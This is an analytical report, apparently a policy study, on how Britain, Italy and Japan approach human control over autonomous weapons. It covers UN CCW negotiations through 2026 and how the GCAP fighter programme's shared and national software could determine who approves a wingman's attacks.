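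According to the ministry, human involvement occurs whenever authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgment to influence, direct or limit a system before, during or after its use. This includes testing, training operators, setting parameters, monitoring performance and investigating attacks. This breadth makes it hard to say how much the pilot must do, because an air force could point to many other people who had exercised judgment.

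The government accepted that human accountability cannot pass to a machine. It agreed that operators need training before they use autonomous weapons but do not need a software engineer's knowledge. It also said that a material change to a weapon could justify another legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger such a review, but the government's reply contained none.

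The committee also wanted the ministry's AI ethics panel to examine autonomous weapons. The panel had helped write the ministry's ethical principles in 2022 but had no part in its policy on LAWS. The ministry replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered the subject. However, the panel only advises, so British officials, like their Japanese counterparts, judge their own ministry's weapons.

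### Policy since the 2025 defence review

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 does not appear to have changed the rule on human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's later report on its responsible AI officers, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), still presented the 2022 principles as the ministry's approach.

In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems. It asked for evidence to help make the rules "as permissive and simple as possible" and speed up delivery (*Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems*, 2026). Simpler rules would not necessarily change who approves an attack, but if the ministry removed some of the checks in JSP 936, it would have less evidence about whether a pilot's control worked.

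Statements by officials and ministers suggested a larger change. On 1 June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that defence officials were considering whether to drop requirements that humans always choose targets. The 2022 policy has no such requirement, because it lets people exercise control by setting parameters. The officials may have meant a stricter operational rule, or the report may have simplified the policy.

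Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told a drone conference in Riga that humans should normally have oversight but that Britain needed to be able to remove it in some circumstances, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. He mentioned missiles that already find and attack a target with little human participation in some phases. His remarks fit the 2022 policy if he meant removing only live supervision, but contradict it if he meant that a weapon could operate with no human control, including limits set in advance.

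A new government under Andy Burnham has since expanded Britain's military AI work. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a September partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. It argues for safeguards such as mandatory testing and greater transparency. The case for transparency is stronger, because JSP 936 already requires teams to test their systems, but outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the ministry applies the directive.

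On 20 October the Foreign Office told Parliament that Britain continued to promote the "safe, legal and ethical" development and use of military AI, but did not mention human involvement (UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026)). In a later answer, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said that there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets, and repeated that it should be context-appropriate (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*). The 2022 formula therefore appears to have survived both the defence review and the change of government.

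### What Britain rules out and what it decides case by case

Britain most clearly rules out an uncrewed wingman that selects and attacks targets with no human supervision or human-set limits. Naming a commander to take responsibility would not be enough, because the ministry requires clear lines of responsibility for any deployment in addition to human control. It also requires human involvement throughout a weapon's life, so careful design alone could not justify leaving people out of its use.

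It is less clear whether Britain rules out a wingman whose pilot approves every target within two seconds without checking it. The pilot has exercised no judgment, so the approval should not count as involvement under the government's 2024 explanation. But the people who tested the wingman, planned its mission and limited its search area did exercise judgment. Officials could decide that their contribution was enough in an empty desert but not near an airport.

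Britain has also published no limits on how long a wingman may search, how large an area it may cover or how many targets it may attack in a pre-authorised attack. JSP 936 requires measures to constrain an AI system's behaviour and suggests limits on place, time or function, but leaves the figures to each project. The ministry could approve a thirty-minute search of one valley, or a six-hour search of a much larger region if it were satisfied that people still had meaningful control.

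That last condition gives officials a basis for refusing very loose limits. In both the 2024 reply and JSP 936, the ministry describes context-appropriate involvement as the means of achieving "meaningful human control", the phrase Japan dropped from its own formula that year. A commander who launches a wingman with orders to attack any radar it finds is involved but has little control over what it hits. A British official could reject the arrangement for that reason, though the published policy does not specify when limits become too loose.

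## How the three governments acted in the United Nations talks

Britain, Italy and Japan all want states to keep addressing the issue of autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and all three accepted the elements that its Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026. They have differed over how soon to negotiate a treaty. In September 2025 Italy and 41 other states declared themselves ready to negotiate, but Japan and Britain did not. A year later Italy was publicly asking for less, and the three governments' positions were closer.

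### From the deadlock of 2021 to the proposals of 2023

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference ended in December 2021 without an agreement to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards legally binding rules. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel, along with a few unnamed states that were also investing heavily in military AI. Both accounts can be right if Japan was one of the unnamed states. Japan had reportedly decided in 2019 to support regulation, so it seems to have wanted rules but not a treaty.

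Italy does not seem to have been pressing for a treaty at that point either. Human Rights Watch's list of 40 countries that had called for new international law on autonomous weapons included neither Italy nor Japan. Italy therefore probably began demanding a binding protocol after 2021.

In 2023 Japan and Britain joined the United States and several others in proposing draft articles to the GGE. The articles contained prohibitions and other measures based on existing IHL, including limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operations. Despite their name, sponsoring them did not commit a government to a treaty, since the United States was a sponsor and still opposes binding rules. Italy was not a sponsor but wants the same four limits, so its absence is weak evidence that the three governments disagree about what air forces may do with a wingman.

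Later that year Italy co-sponsored a draft resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so Japan and Italy both submitted detailed papers in 2024. Italy argued for a binding protocol in its paper. Japan asked for effective rules but did not say they had to be legally binding.

### What each government signed or voted for

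In the table, "probably" marks an entry that still needs checking against an official list of supporters or a record of the vote. "Not confirmed" means there is too little evidence to give an answer.

| Text or vote | Japan | Italy | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft articles, 2023 | Co-sponsored | Did not sponsor | Co-sponsored |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Probably endorsed | Endorsed | Probably endorsed |
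| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Probably endorsed | Probably endorsed | Probably endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Probably endorsed | Endorsed | Probably endorsed |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Paris Declaration on human control, 2025 | Not confirmed | Endorsed | Not confirmed |
| Statement by 42 states, September 2025 | Did not join | Joined | Did not join |
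| General Assembly resolution, 2023 | Probably voted for | Co-sponsored the draft, probably voted for | Probably voted for |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Probably voted for | Probably voted for | Probably voted for |
| General Assembly committee vote, October 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The US-launched Political Declaration is not binding and does not ban any type of weapon, so a government can support it and still build a wingman that chooses its own targets. The documents from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, are not binding either.

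The most useful thing to find out would be whether Japan endorsed the Paris Declaration. If it did so a few months after dropping "meaningful human control" from its own formula, that would suggest it had no objection to the word "control" itself. We would learn less from a British endorsement, because Britain already uses the word in its national policy.

Votes in the General Assembly are even weaker evidence of whether a government wants a treaty. According to Anews, the ICRC urged states in November 2026 to act on the call to negotiate an instrument that 163 countries had backed in a committee vote in October. But at the Review Conference a few weeks later, only about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Many governments evidently vote for the resolution without wanting a binding treaty soon,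 and Japan and Britain could be among them even if they voted for it.

### The 42 states ready to negotiate

The three governments differed most clearly over the joint statement of September 2025. Brazil delivered it on the last day of that month's GGE session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW parties and three observer states as supporters, including Italy but not Japan or Britain.

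The supporters considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and thought negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements later. They endorsed prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on "the design and use of others". They did not write that the instrument had to be legally binding, but they cited the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as an example.

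Britain more likely stayed out because of the statement's call for negotiations than because of its language on human control. In 2024 the British government had refused to define autonomous weapons, partly because it feared a treaty banning some of them. The language on human control is an unlikely obstacle, because the supporters welcomed growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Britain has used "context-appropriate" since 2022.

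France, Germany and Spain all joined, even though they were then planning a combat aircraft of their own with uncrewed wingmen. They evidently believed they could negotiate rules without giving up the project. Building a fighter therefore does not explain why Japan and Britain stayed out either.

Italy stayed with the group as it grew that autumn. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, Japan (2025) praised the convention as a place to consider weapons from security, technical, military and legal perspectives. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, which is a majority, but the CCW requires consensus.

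### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report, which contains non-binding elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026 after talks that ran into the night. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, and both the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to a treaty. Four days later the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the elements to officials preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records British, Italian and Japanese views on the elements.

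#### The definition of LAWS

The elements define LAWS by what a system can do, as the chair explained before the GGE adopted them. A wingman that can choose its own targets within a class is therefore a LAWS, while one that can attack only a particular formation that people have chosen seems to fall outside the definition.

To build a wingman that is not a LAWS, engineers would therefore have to leave out zone mode, in which the machine picks targets within limits set by a pilot. Switching it off would not be enough if the software could still pick targets this way. According to the United Nations transcript, only Türkiye spoke after the chair read out his explanation, and it called the definition descriptive and open to later revision.

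The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS also described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. If the final text kept that wording, a lawyer could argue that a wingman and the GCAP fighter software that assigns its tasks form one system. On that reading, the definition would cover part of the crewed aircraft.

#### Human judgment and control

The elements require human judgment and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and they specify how people exercise both. Italy's delegate described this as human judgment and control "exercised directly or indirectly". A pilot who approves an attack on a particular radar exercises control directly, while one who clears the wingman to attack type A radars in a valley for thirty minutes presumably does so indirectly. The elements therefore seem to leave room for pre-authorised engagement.

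The word order may matter too. In the older phrase "human judgment and control", the word "human" can describe both nouns. In September the United States, Türkiye and the chair spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order only the judgment is clearly human, so a government could argue that software which keeps a wingman inside its valley supplies some of the control. France, Italy and Human Rights Watch still described the result as requiring human control. Negotiators have probably only postponed this disagreement.

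Delegations also disagreed about how practical the elements are. Italy said they contained concrete measures for human judgment and control. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply them. France was happier with the outcome than Panama but said several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

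Italy had supported provisions on both of those subjects in March. Without a limit on changing mission parameters, nothing in the elements would clearly prevent a wingman from leaving its assigned valley. Türkiye was still commenting on a mission parameters provision on the afternoon of 4 September, so negotiators may have cut or narrowed it in the last hours.

The chair had also changed the requirement that people understand a weapon. On 3 September he said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood" (the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Italy had wanted people to understand a weapon "adequately". The chair's version is arguably looser, because a wingman with a good manual could meet it even if the pilot had never read the manual.

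Human Rights Watch reports that negotiators also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have helped investigators after a mistake. If an uncrewed wingman hit a civilian radar, for example, they would need to find out whether the pilot set the wrong limits or the software misread the signal.

#### Prohibited weapons

The elements follow the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch describes the restricted weapons as systems that cannot comply with the law, and all three partners already accept that states must not use them. The elements do not appear to ban a wingman merely because it selects and attacks targets without a pilot's approval.

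In August the ICRC (2026) supported four paragraphs of prohibitions in the July draft. The chair removed one of them on 3 September, shortly before negotiators reached agreement. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered the manufacture of weapons. The chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He added that the paragraph might return in future negotiations.

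The final text also drops any reference to design and development, which is probably the most important deletion for an aircraft still being designed. The text now concentrates on how states use LAWS. This partly addresses Italy's concern in March that a ban on making unlawful LAWS could hold back research. The text is also narrower than the national policies of Japan and Britain, which reject developing fully autonomous weapons as well as using them.

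### What the partners thought of the result

Japan told the GGE on 3 September that it broadly supported the revised draft. It still had some preferences but thought finishing in time was more important. Britain called the draft clearer and more concise, and wanted the text to be legally and operationally sound. It expected legal and technical experts to discuss elsewhere what the principles meant. That approach suits British policy, which is to decide the appropriate amount of human involvement for each weapon.

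After the GGE adopted the elements, Britain and Japan praised the agreement without mentioning anything they had lost. Italy was more open about its disappointment and said it had begun the process three years earlier "with a higher level of ambition". It still welcomed the definition as broad enough for states to refine when they negotiate an instrument.

The partners' requests for the Review Conference were similar:

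- **Britain** wanted a new mandate that built on the GGE's results, commanded broad support and preserved the consensus.
- **Italy** wanted an agreed approach that would move towards "effective multilateral governance".
- **Japan** wanted the GGE to continue its work and develop rules that could command consensus.

None of these September statements included a request for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. At the same meeting, Austria, South Africa and Switzerland did ask for negotiations. France said it could support negotiations but would also work on a mandate acceptable to everyone. Italy therefore spoke more cautiously than France, although both had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate.

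Japan insisted on consensus. Its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament argued that this would help make the rules effective, and stressed that the CCW includes major powers (Ichikawa, 2026). This is a serious argument, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the states with the most military power. But consensus also lets any of them block a binding treaty, and the United States and Russia say they do not want one.

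States have also made useful rules without the major powers. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the CCW. Britain, Italy and Japan joined both treaties, accepting binding limits on their own weapons even though the United States, Russia and China did not join.

### The mandate of November 2026

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. None of the GCAP partners sponsored the proposal. Human Rights Watch and two other organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

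Khaama Press reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) now has two years to do so and will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

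The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate. Italy has asked for this structure, but the agreement does not include the binding protocol it wanted. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

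The result is closest to what Britain and Japan asked for in September, because it continues work within the CCW and preserves the consensus. Italy could accept it as a step towards its goal. Published accounts do not make clear how hard each government argued for its position during the week in November, so their September statements are the best available guide.

### What a binding protocol would change for the aircraft

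A protocol could take effect before the GCAP fighter enters service but would probably come too late to influence its basic design. The GGE has until 2028, and Edgewing's current contract ends in December 2027. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The protocol on blinding lasers took effect almost three years after its adoption in 1995. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in 2031, when changing the messages between fighter and wingman might already be expensive.

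A protocol would make the partners' commitments harder to abandon. A new cabinet in Japan or Britain could currently drop its country's policy against fully autonomous weapons without breaking a treaty. If both countries joined a protocol that prohibited such weapons, a later government would have to withdraw from it before dropping the policy.

If negotiators keep defining LAWS by what a system can do, the rules would cover a wingman with zone mode in its software from its first day in service, even if its pilots approved every attack. The air force might then have to review, test and explain zone mode before anyone planned to use it. This would be a useful safeguard, because pressure to switch on an available function could grow quickly in a war.

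A protocol might change little about the pilot's job. If it required only control and human judgment, exercised directly or indirectly, Italy could insist that pilots approve an attack on each radar, while Britain could let them approve attacks on a type of radar within a valley, and both could claim to comply. To remove that difference, negotiators would have to agree on more specific rules, such as a maximum search time or a requirement that a wingman hold its fire when it loses contact.

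Without a new protocol, the partners would still have to obey international humanitarian law and review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A new protocol that only repeated these duties would make the most difference for countries outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, if they joined the new one.

Each state decides whether to accept a CCW protocol, so Italy could join one that Japan and Britain rejected. If the protocol restricted only use, Italy could switch off a prohibited mode on its own aircraft while its partners kept it. A ban on development would be harder to accommodate, because Italy would be paying Edgewing to develop an aircraft with a function that Italy had promised not to help create.

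## Which parts of GCAP are shared and which are national

Britain, Italy and Japan are designing the crewed fighter together, including its sensors and communications, but each country will choose its own uncrewed wingmen. It is less clear how they will divide the software and data that turn a radar signal into a proposed target and a pilot's approval into an order to attack. A national commitment on human control can restrict the shared design only through the parts the partners develop together.

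### How the partners set requirements

The three governments signed the GCAP treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023 and ratified it in 2024. Under the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), a Steering Committee with equal numbers of representatives from each country directs the programme. The GCAP Agency manages the programme from design to disposal, under the committee's control.

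The Steering Committee sets the requirements. The Agency translates them into technical requirements and writes these into contracts, and Edgewing designs an aircraft to meet them. Suppose the committee decided that a pilot must be able to cancel a wingman's attack at any time before launch. The Agency might then set a maximum delay between the pilot pressing a button and the fighter sending the cancel order, and Edgewing could build and test a system to meet that limit. If the requirement proved impossible to meet, the Agency would have to propose a solution to the committee.

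The Agency can also place contracts for something that only one or two countries want. Britain could therefore ask for a function that lets a pilot clear a wingman to attack any type A radar in a valley, even if Italy and Japan did not want it. The treaty does not settle whether they could object if Edgewing put that function into software that all three countries use.

Most of the Agency's staff are officials from the three governments, but the governments may not try to influence how they do their jobs. For example, Japan could not properly tell a Japanese engineer at the Agency to reject a function, and would have to object through its representatives on the Steering Committee.

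### Whether one government can block a decision

The treaty does not establish whether one government can veto a requirement, because it leaves the Steering Committee's decision process to a further arrangement between the national authorities. That arrangement may well require all three governments to agree on requirements. The treaty itself requires unanimity for some decisions, such as creating subcommittees, admitting new members, amending the treaty and dissolving the organisation, but this does not settle whether other decisions need less than unanimity.

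A government without a formal veto would still have influence, because all three pay for the programme and any of them can leave after consulting the others, normally with 12 months' notice. They have also agreed to settle disputes about the treaty by consultation, so two partners could not use it to take the third to court. The other two would therefore have good reason to compromise with a government that refuses on principle to pay for a function. A threat to leave would often be hard to believe, though, since Japan is anxious to have the fighter by 2035 and would be giving it up over one software mode. Canada became an observer in July 2026 but has no part in decisions, according to the UK Government's *Canada joins next-generation fighter jet programme as first Observer Nation*.

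A disagreement might also never reach the Steering Committee. Replying to MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), the British government wrote that it wanted an organisation able to take decisions quickly and "at the appropriate level". This is a sensible aim, given the MPs' warning against repeating the delays of the Eurofighter Typhoon, but it could let engineers settle how a pilot approves a target as a detail of the cockpit display, before anyone responsible for policy on autonomous weapons has seen it.

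### What the treaty omits

The treaty does not mention AI, autonomy, the release of weapons or a country's right to modify its own aircraft. Its preamble refers in general terms to emerging technology and to "national sovereignty and freedom of action". The treaty also forbids reservations (formal exceptions a state makes when it joins), so Japan could not have ratified it with an exception for fully autonomous weapons.

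Some of the general provisions could still help a government apply its commitment. The Agency must comply with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party", and a Japanese official could argue that these include the rule against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The argument is not very strong, because the rule is a policy that Japan's defence ministry can revise, and it may not count as a regulatory requirement. The legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a better candidate, since it binds all three countries. The partners must also implement the GCAP treaty in accordance with international law.

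The treaty also requires the governments to support, to the maximum extent possible, the transfer between them of all information GCAP generates. Japanese reviewers who wanted to know what evidence a pilot sees before approving a target could use this provision to request the display's specification. They might not get all of it, because the treaty lets governments take account of their national security and legal obligations.

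National auditors have a clearer right to examine the Agency's documents, but only to audit their own administrations and report to their parliaments. The treaty does not give weapons reviewers an equivalent right.

### Edgewing as design authority

As design authority, Edgewing will oversee engineering, airworthiness and certification "across all phases of development", according to UK Defence Journal. Airforce Technology reported that it will keep the role throughout the aircraft's service life. If so, it could still be approving changes decades after 2035.

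Edgewing's role is to assess whether a proposed change would keep the aircraft safe and working as designed, not to decide whom an air force may attack. If the Italian air force wanted pilots to confirm each target a second time just before launch, Edgewing would have to check that the new prompt did not hide a collision warning or delay a missile fired in self-defence. It would have no authority to decide whether Italian policy required the prompt.

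Edgewing's approval would matter most for changes to the software itself. An air force would probably not need new approval to shorten a wingman's permitted search from thirty minutes to ten, using a menu that Edgewing had already tested. It would probably need approval to add a new kind of order that the fighter could not yet send. How much the partners can do without Edgewing will therefore depend partly on how many options the company builds in at the start.

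### From the airframe to the mission data

The table shows who develops or chooses each layer of the system and what part that layer plays in an attack. "Unclear" means it is not known how the partners will divide the work or control the result.

| Layer | Shared or national | Its part in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Shared | Holds the cockpit and the weapons bay |
| Sensors | Shared development | Determine what the fighter detects and what evidence the pilot can see |
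| Communications | Shared development, but unclear for messages to wingmen | Carry approvals and cancellations |
| Mission software | Unclear, probably with a shared core | Presents targets and asks the pilot for approval |
| Weapons integration | Shared weapons bay, probably national choice of weapons | Lets the aircraft carry and release a particular missile or bomb |
| Mission data | Unclear | Tells the software which signals belong to which radars |
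| Uncrewed wingmen | National | Search for targets and carry out attacks |

Companies from all three countries are developing the sensors and communications. Leonardo's *GCAP’s ISANKE & ICS domain partners welcome three-nation treaty* (2023) names them as Leonardo's British business, Mitsubishi Electric of Japan, and Leonardo and ELT Group of Italy. Their equipment is meant to give the crew "mission-critical information" and help the aircraft protect itself.

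According to Janes, each country will also have its own flying testbed, an aircraft that carries the new electronics before the fighter exists. Japanese officials could use theirs to measure how often the sensors mistake a civilian radar for a military one, without relying entirely on Edgewing's figures.

Even with a shared radio, the partners still have to decide which messages the fighter can send. To approve an attack on one radar, the pilot needs a message that identifies the radar and another that cancels the approval. Clearing a wingman to search a whole valley requires a message with a target type, a boundary and an expiry time. If the partners leave this message out, pilots cannot give that clearance from the cockpit, although a mission planner might still load it into the wingman before take-off.

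Mission software combines the sensor data, shows targets to the pilot and records what the pilot approves. The British government expects AI in the crewed aircraft to task sensors, sort data and analyse intense combat situations. That suggests a common core, since all three air forces will fly the same aircraft. The most important unknown about the programme is who will write the part that handles the pilot's approval, and whether each country may replace it with its own, because the same sensors and radio could be used whether the pilot checks every target or none.

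Mission data includes the library of signals that lets the software identify a source as a particular type of radar. Two air forces with identical software but different libraries could receive different targets in the same area. Each has a reason not to share its library, because the contents reveal what it knows about an enemy's radars. An air force could also use data to restrict its wingmen without changing the software, for example by leaving a type of radar off the list of permitted targets when civilian airports use similar radars.

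Weapons are easier to vary. Group Captain Bill Sanders, who leads the British team that sets requirements for future combat aircraft, wants the weapons bay to accept any armament used by the partners, NATO or the United States (Kington, 2025, *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open*). He expects air forces to use up their own stocks quickly in a war and need other countries' weapons. He also wants pilots to be able to start with expensive missiles and switch to cheap unguided bombs as the enemy's defences weaken.

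An open weapons bay would let a partner country add autonomy through its choice of missile. Some missiles can search for a target after launch, so a country could keep strict rules in the fighter's software and still buy a missile that picks between several radars by itself. Sanders was speaking for Britain, so the three governments may not have adopted the open bay as a common requirement.

### Japan's freedom to modify the fighter

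Japan wants GCAP to make it less dependent on the United States. *The Damage from Doubt*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the programme as Japan's escape from the dominance of the American combat aircraft industry, after a disappointing experience working with the United States on the F-2. Being able to upgrade the fighter without asking permission would be a large part of that independence.

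The British government has used the phrase "Freedom of Modification" for the partners' ability to change the aircraft. It told MPs in March 2025 that the joint venture supported the partners' "individual and collective" freedom to act and to modify the aircraft, but it did not define either kind. Collective freedom presumably means that the three governments can change the fighter together without an outsider's consent. Individual freedom would also let Japan change its own fleet when Britain and Italy disagreed. Japan would need this to enforce a stricter national rule on human control.

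To use that freedom on engagement software, Japan would need the source code and the tools to test a new version. It would also need the right to use designs that the companies own jointly, and an agreement with Edgewing about who approves the result. With all of these, Japanese engineers could

- make the software ask for a second confirmation just before a wingman fires,
- display the radar data behind each label,
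- stop the software from accepting an approval until the pilot has opened that data, or
- delete the message that clears a wingman to search a whole area.

Without the source code, Japan could probably only choose between options that Edgewing had already written.

The same freedom would let Japan add an area clearance that its partners had left out. A government that wants to tighten its software unilaterally therefore has to accept that its partners can loosen theirs. One safeguard on the Japanese side is that the defence ministry's Guideline would apply more clearly to a modification the ministry ran as its own development project than it does to Edgewing's joint design.

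Separate versions would also be expensive. The British government says the partners are designing the fighter for "continuous spiral upgrades", meaning frequent small improvements instead of occasional large ones. If Japan rewrote the approval screen, its engineers would have to check after every upgrade that their version still worked. A shared option that each country can switch on or off would be cheaper, so the partners have a practical reason to negotiate the options now, even if each is free to write its own later.

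### Wingmen that each country chooses

Britain, Italy and Japan will each decide independently which uncrewed aircraft fly with the fighter, according to UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm participation in new fighter programme*. The article relays UK Defence Journal's report of the British defence minister Luke Pollard's answer to a question in Parliament about Boeing's offer of an uncrewed aircraft to Japan. It does not quote Pollard on the countries deciding independently, so that wording may be the journalist's.

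Other evidence also suggests that uncrewed aircraft may be national rather than shared. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told Kington that he expected each country to have its own, though he thought they might eventually agree on a shared one. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, an industry witness told MPs that partners could work with other countries to develop elements other than the crewed aircraft. The British government also treats uncrewed aircraft as part of its wider national combat air system, not the core GCAP fighter.

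The connection between fighter and wingman is harder to design when each country chooses its own wingmen. Sanders said the fighter must be able to work with whatever drones it finds, which he called "no mean feat". The head of Eurofighter, Jorge Tamarit-Degenhardt, worried that adapting the Eurofighter to different customers' drones could be costly. A standard set of messages would reduce the cost, but the countries would then have to decide the wording of those messages together, even though the wingmen are national.

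Britain has its own wingman programme, Storm Fighter, and intends the aircraft to fly with the Typhoon, the F-35 and the GCAP fighter, which Britain calls Tempest (Defence Online). The defence ministry wants a demonstrator flying by 2030, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK autonomous jet demonstrator to fly by at least 2030*. That would let British pilots try different ways of approving a wingman's attacks before the GCAP fighter enters service.

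#### Japan and the MQ-28

Japan is developing its own technology and also studying foreign aircraft, most openly the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with Australia. Japan and Australia have agreed to carry out joint activities with it, and Japan's defence ministry expects to learn about the difficulties of operating wingmen alongside crewed aircraft (Kadidal, in *Japan, Australia to co-operate on MQ-28A to advance JASDF manned-unmanned teaming*). Boeing has since offered the aircraft to Japan, according to Air Data News' *Boeing pitches Australian developed MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Japan*. Neither the agreement nor the offer commits Japan to buying it.

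The MQ-28 Ghost Bat has already flown in trials with crewed aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence described one in which a single operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took control of two Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target (*Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone*, 2025). The department also announced that, six months later, a Ghost Bat flying with an E-7A and a crewed fighter destroyed a target drone with a live air-to-air missile (*Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025).

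These trials are good evidence that one person can direct two such aircraft and that the aircraft can shoot, but weaker evidence about human control in a war. The operator in the earlier trial was aboard a radar aircraft, while a fighter pilot would have to supervise the wingmen while also flying and avoiding missiles. A pilot near an airliner's route would also have doubts about a target's identity that don't arise with a target drone over a test range.

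Japanese companies are working on alternatives. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and BAE Systems both showed models of AI-equipped uncrewed aircraft at an exhibition in October 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that these aircraft could operate with the GCAP fighter. They were company concepts that no air force had ordered. Japan's defence ministry has its own research project on AI for uncrewed aircraft, which runs until 2027.

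The Guideline's reviews cover only research and development, so they might not apply if Japan bought the MQ-28 as a finished aircraft. If Japan paid for changes to the aircraft's targeting software, that work might count as a development project. Reviewers could then examine the changes, but they might have little power over the original software. Japan's general promise and its duty to review new weapons under Article 36 would apply in either case.

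### What officials have said about the pilot and AI

Officials have explained how AI might help the pilot but have said little about which decisions the pilot must keep. Some of their statements also commit the designers to more than others do. A useful way to judge a statement is to ask whether an engineer could check the finished aircraft against it.

Pollard's answer to MPs in October 2024 comes closest to a requirement. Parallel Parliament's *Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) quotes him as saying that the core aircraft "is being designed to be crewed when it comes into service". An engineer can check whether an aircraft has a cockpit, and a cockpit means someone aboard could approve attacks. But Pollard did not promise that the crew would approve attacks, and he was speaking only of the aircraft's entry into service. He also called the programme a path towards advanced uncrewed aircraft.

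Two months later another defence minister, Maria Eagle, said the government's assessment was that pilots would "still have a crucial role to play" at that point, according to Parallel Parliament. This forecast is vague, because a pilot who decides whether to send a wingman into the valley has a crucial role even if the wingman then selects every radar it attacks.

The government's reply of March 2025 was more informative because it named specific functions: tasking sensors, sorting data and analysing combat situations. The first two support the pilot without deciding on an attack. The third could affect that decision, since software that ranks threats influences which one the pilot attacks first. The government also expected future uncrewed aircraft to operate "with a high degree of autonomy", but did not specify whether that autonomy would cover only flying and navigation or also the choice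 of targets.

Sanders's remarks on drones and weapons show what the British requirements team wants. Engineers could test an aircraft against them once someone had listed the drones and weapons. The remarks concern compatibility and do not address who approves an attack.

Other statements are publicity. When Canada became an observer, the UK Government announced that the fighter would use "advanced autonomy, AI, uncrewed systems and next-generation sensors". Edgewing has also described the fighter as a "flying team captain". Both descriptions are compatible with a pilot who confirms every target and with one who assigns a wingman an area and doesn't confirm its targets there.

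A real requirement on engagement authority would have to be much more specific than anything these officials said. For example, it could prohibit the fighter from sending an order to fire unless the pilot has confirmed that particular target within the previous thirty seconds. The partners might have such a requirement in a classified document, or they might not have written one yet, since the contract of July 2026 is meant to establish the aircraft's key requirements.

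### How a national commitment could enter the design

A government can shape the shared aircraft most directly through the common requirements. A witness told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the partners intended to set these as late as feasible to keep the programme flexible. Setting them late gives a government more time to work out what its commitment to human control means for the cockpit, but leaves Edgewing less time to build it.

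The GCAP partners could fairly easily agree that the software must be able to require a pilot's confirmation for every target, because an air force that disliked the function could leave it off. They would find it much harder to agree that the software must always require confirmation. Britain accepts that setting a wingman's limits in advance can be enough human involvement, so it would have to give up an option that its own policy permits.

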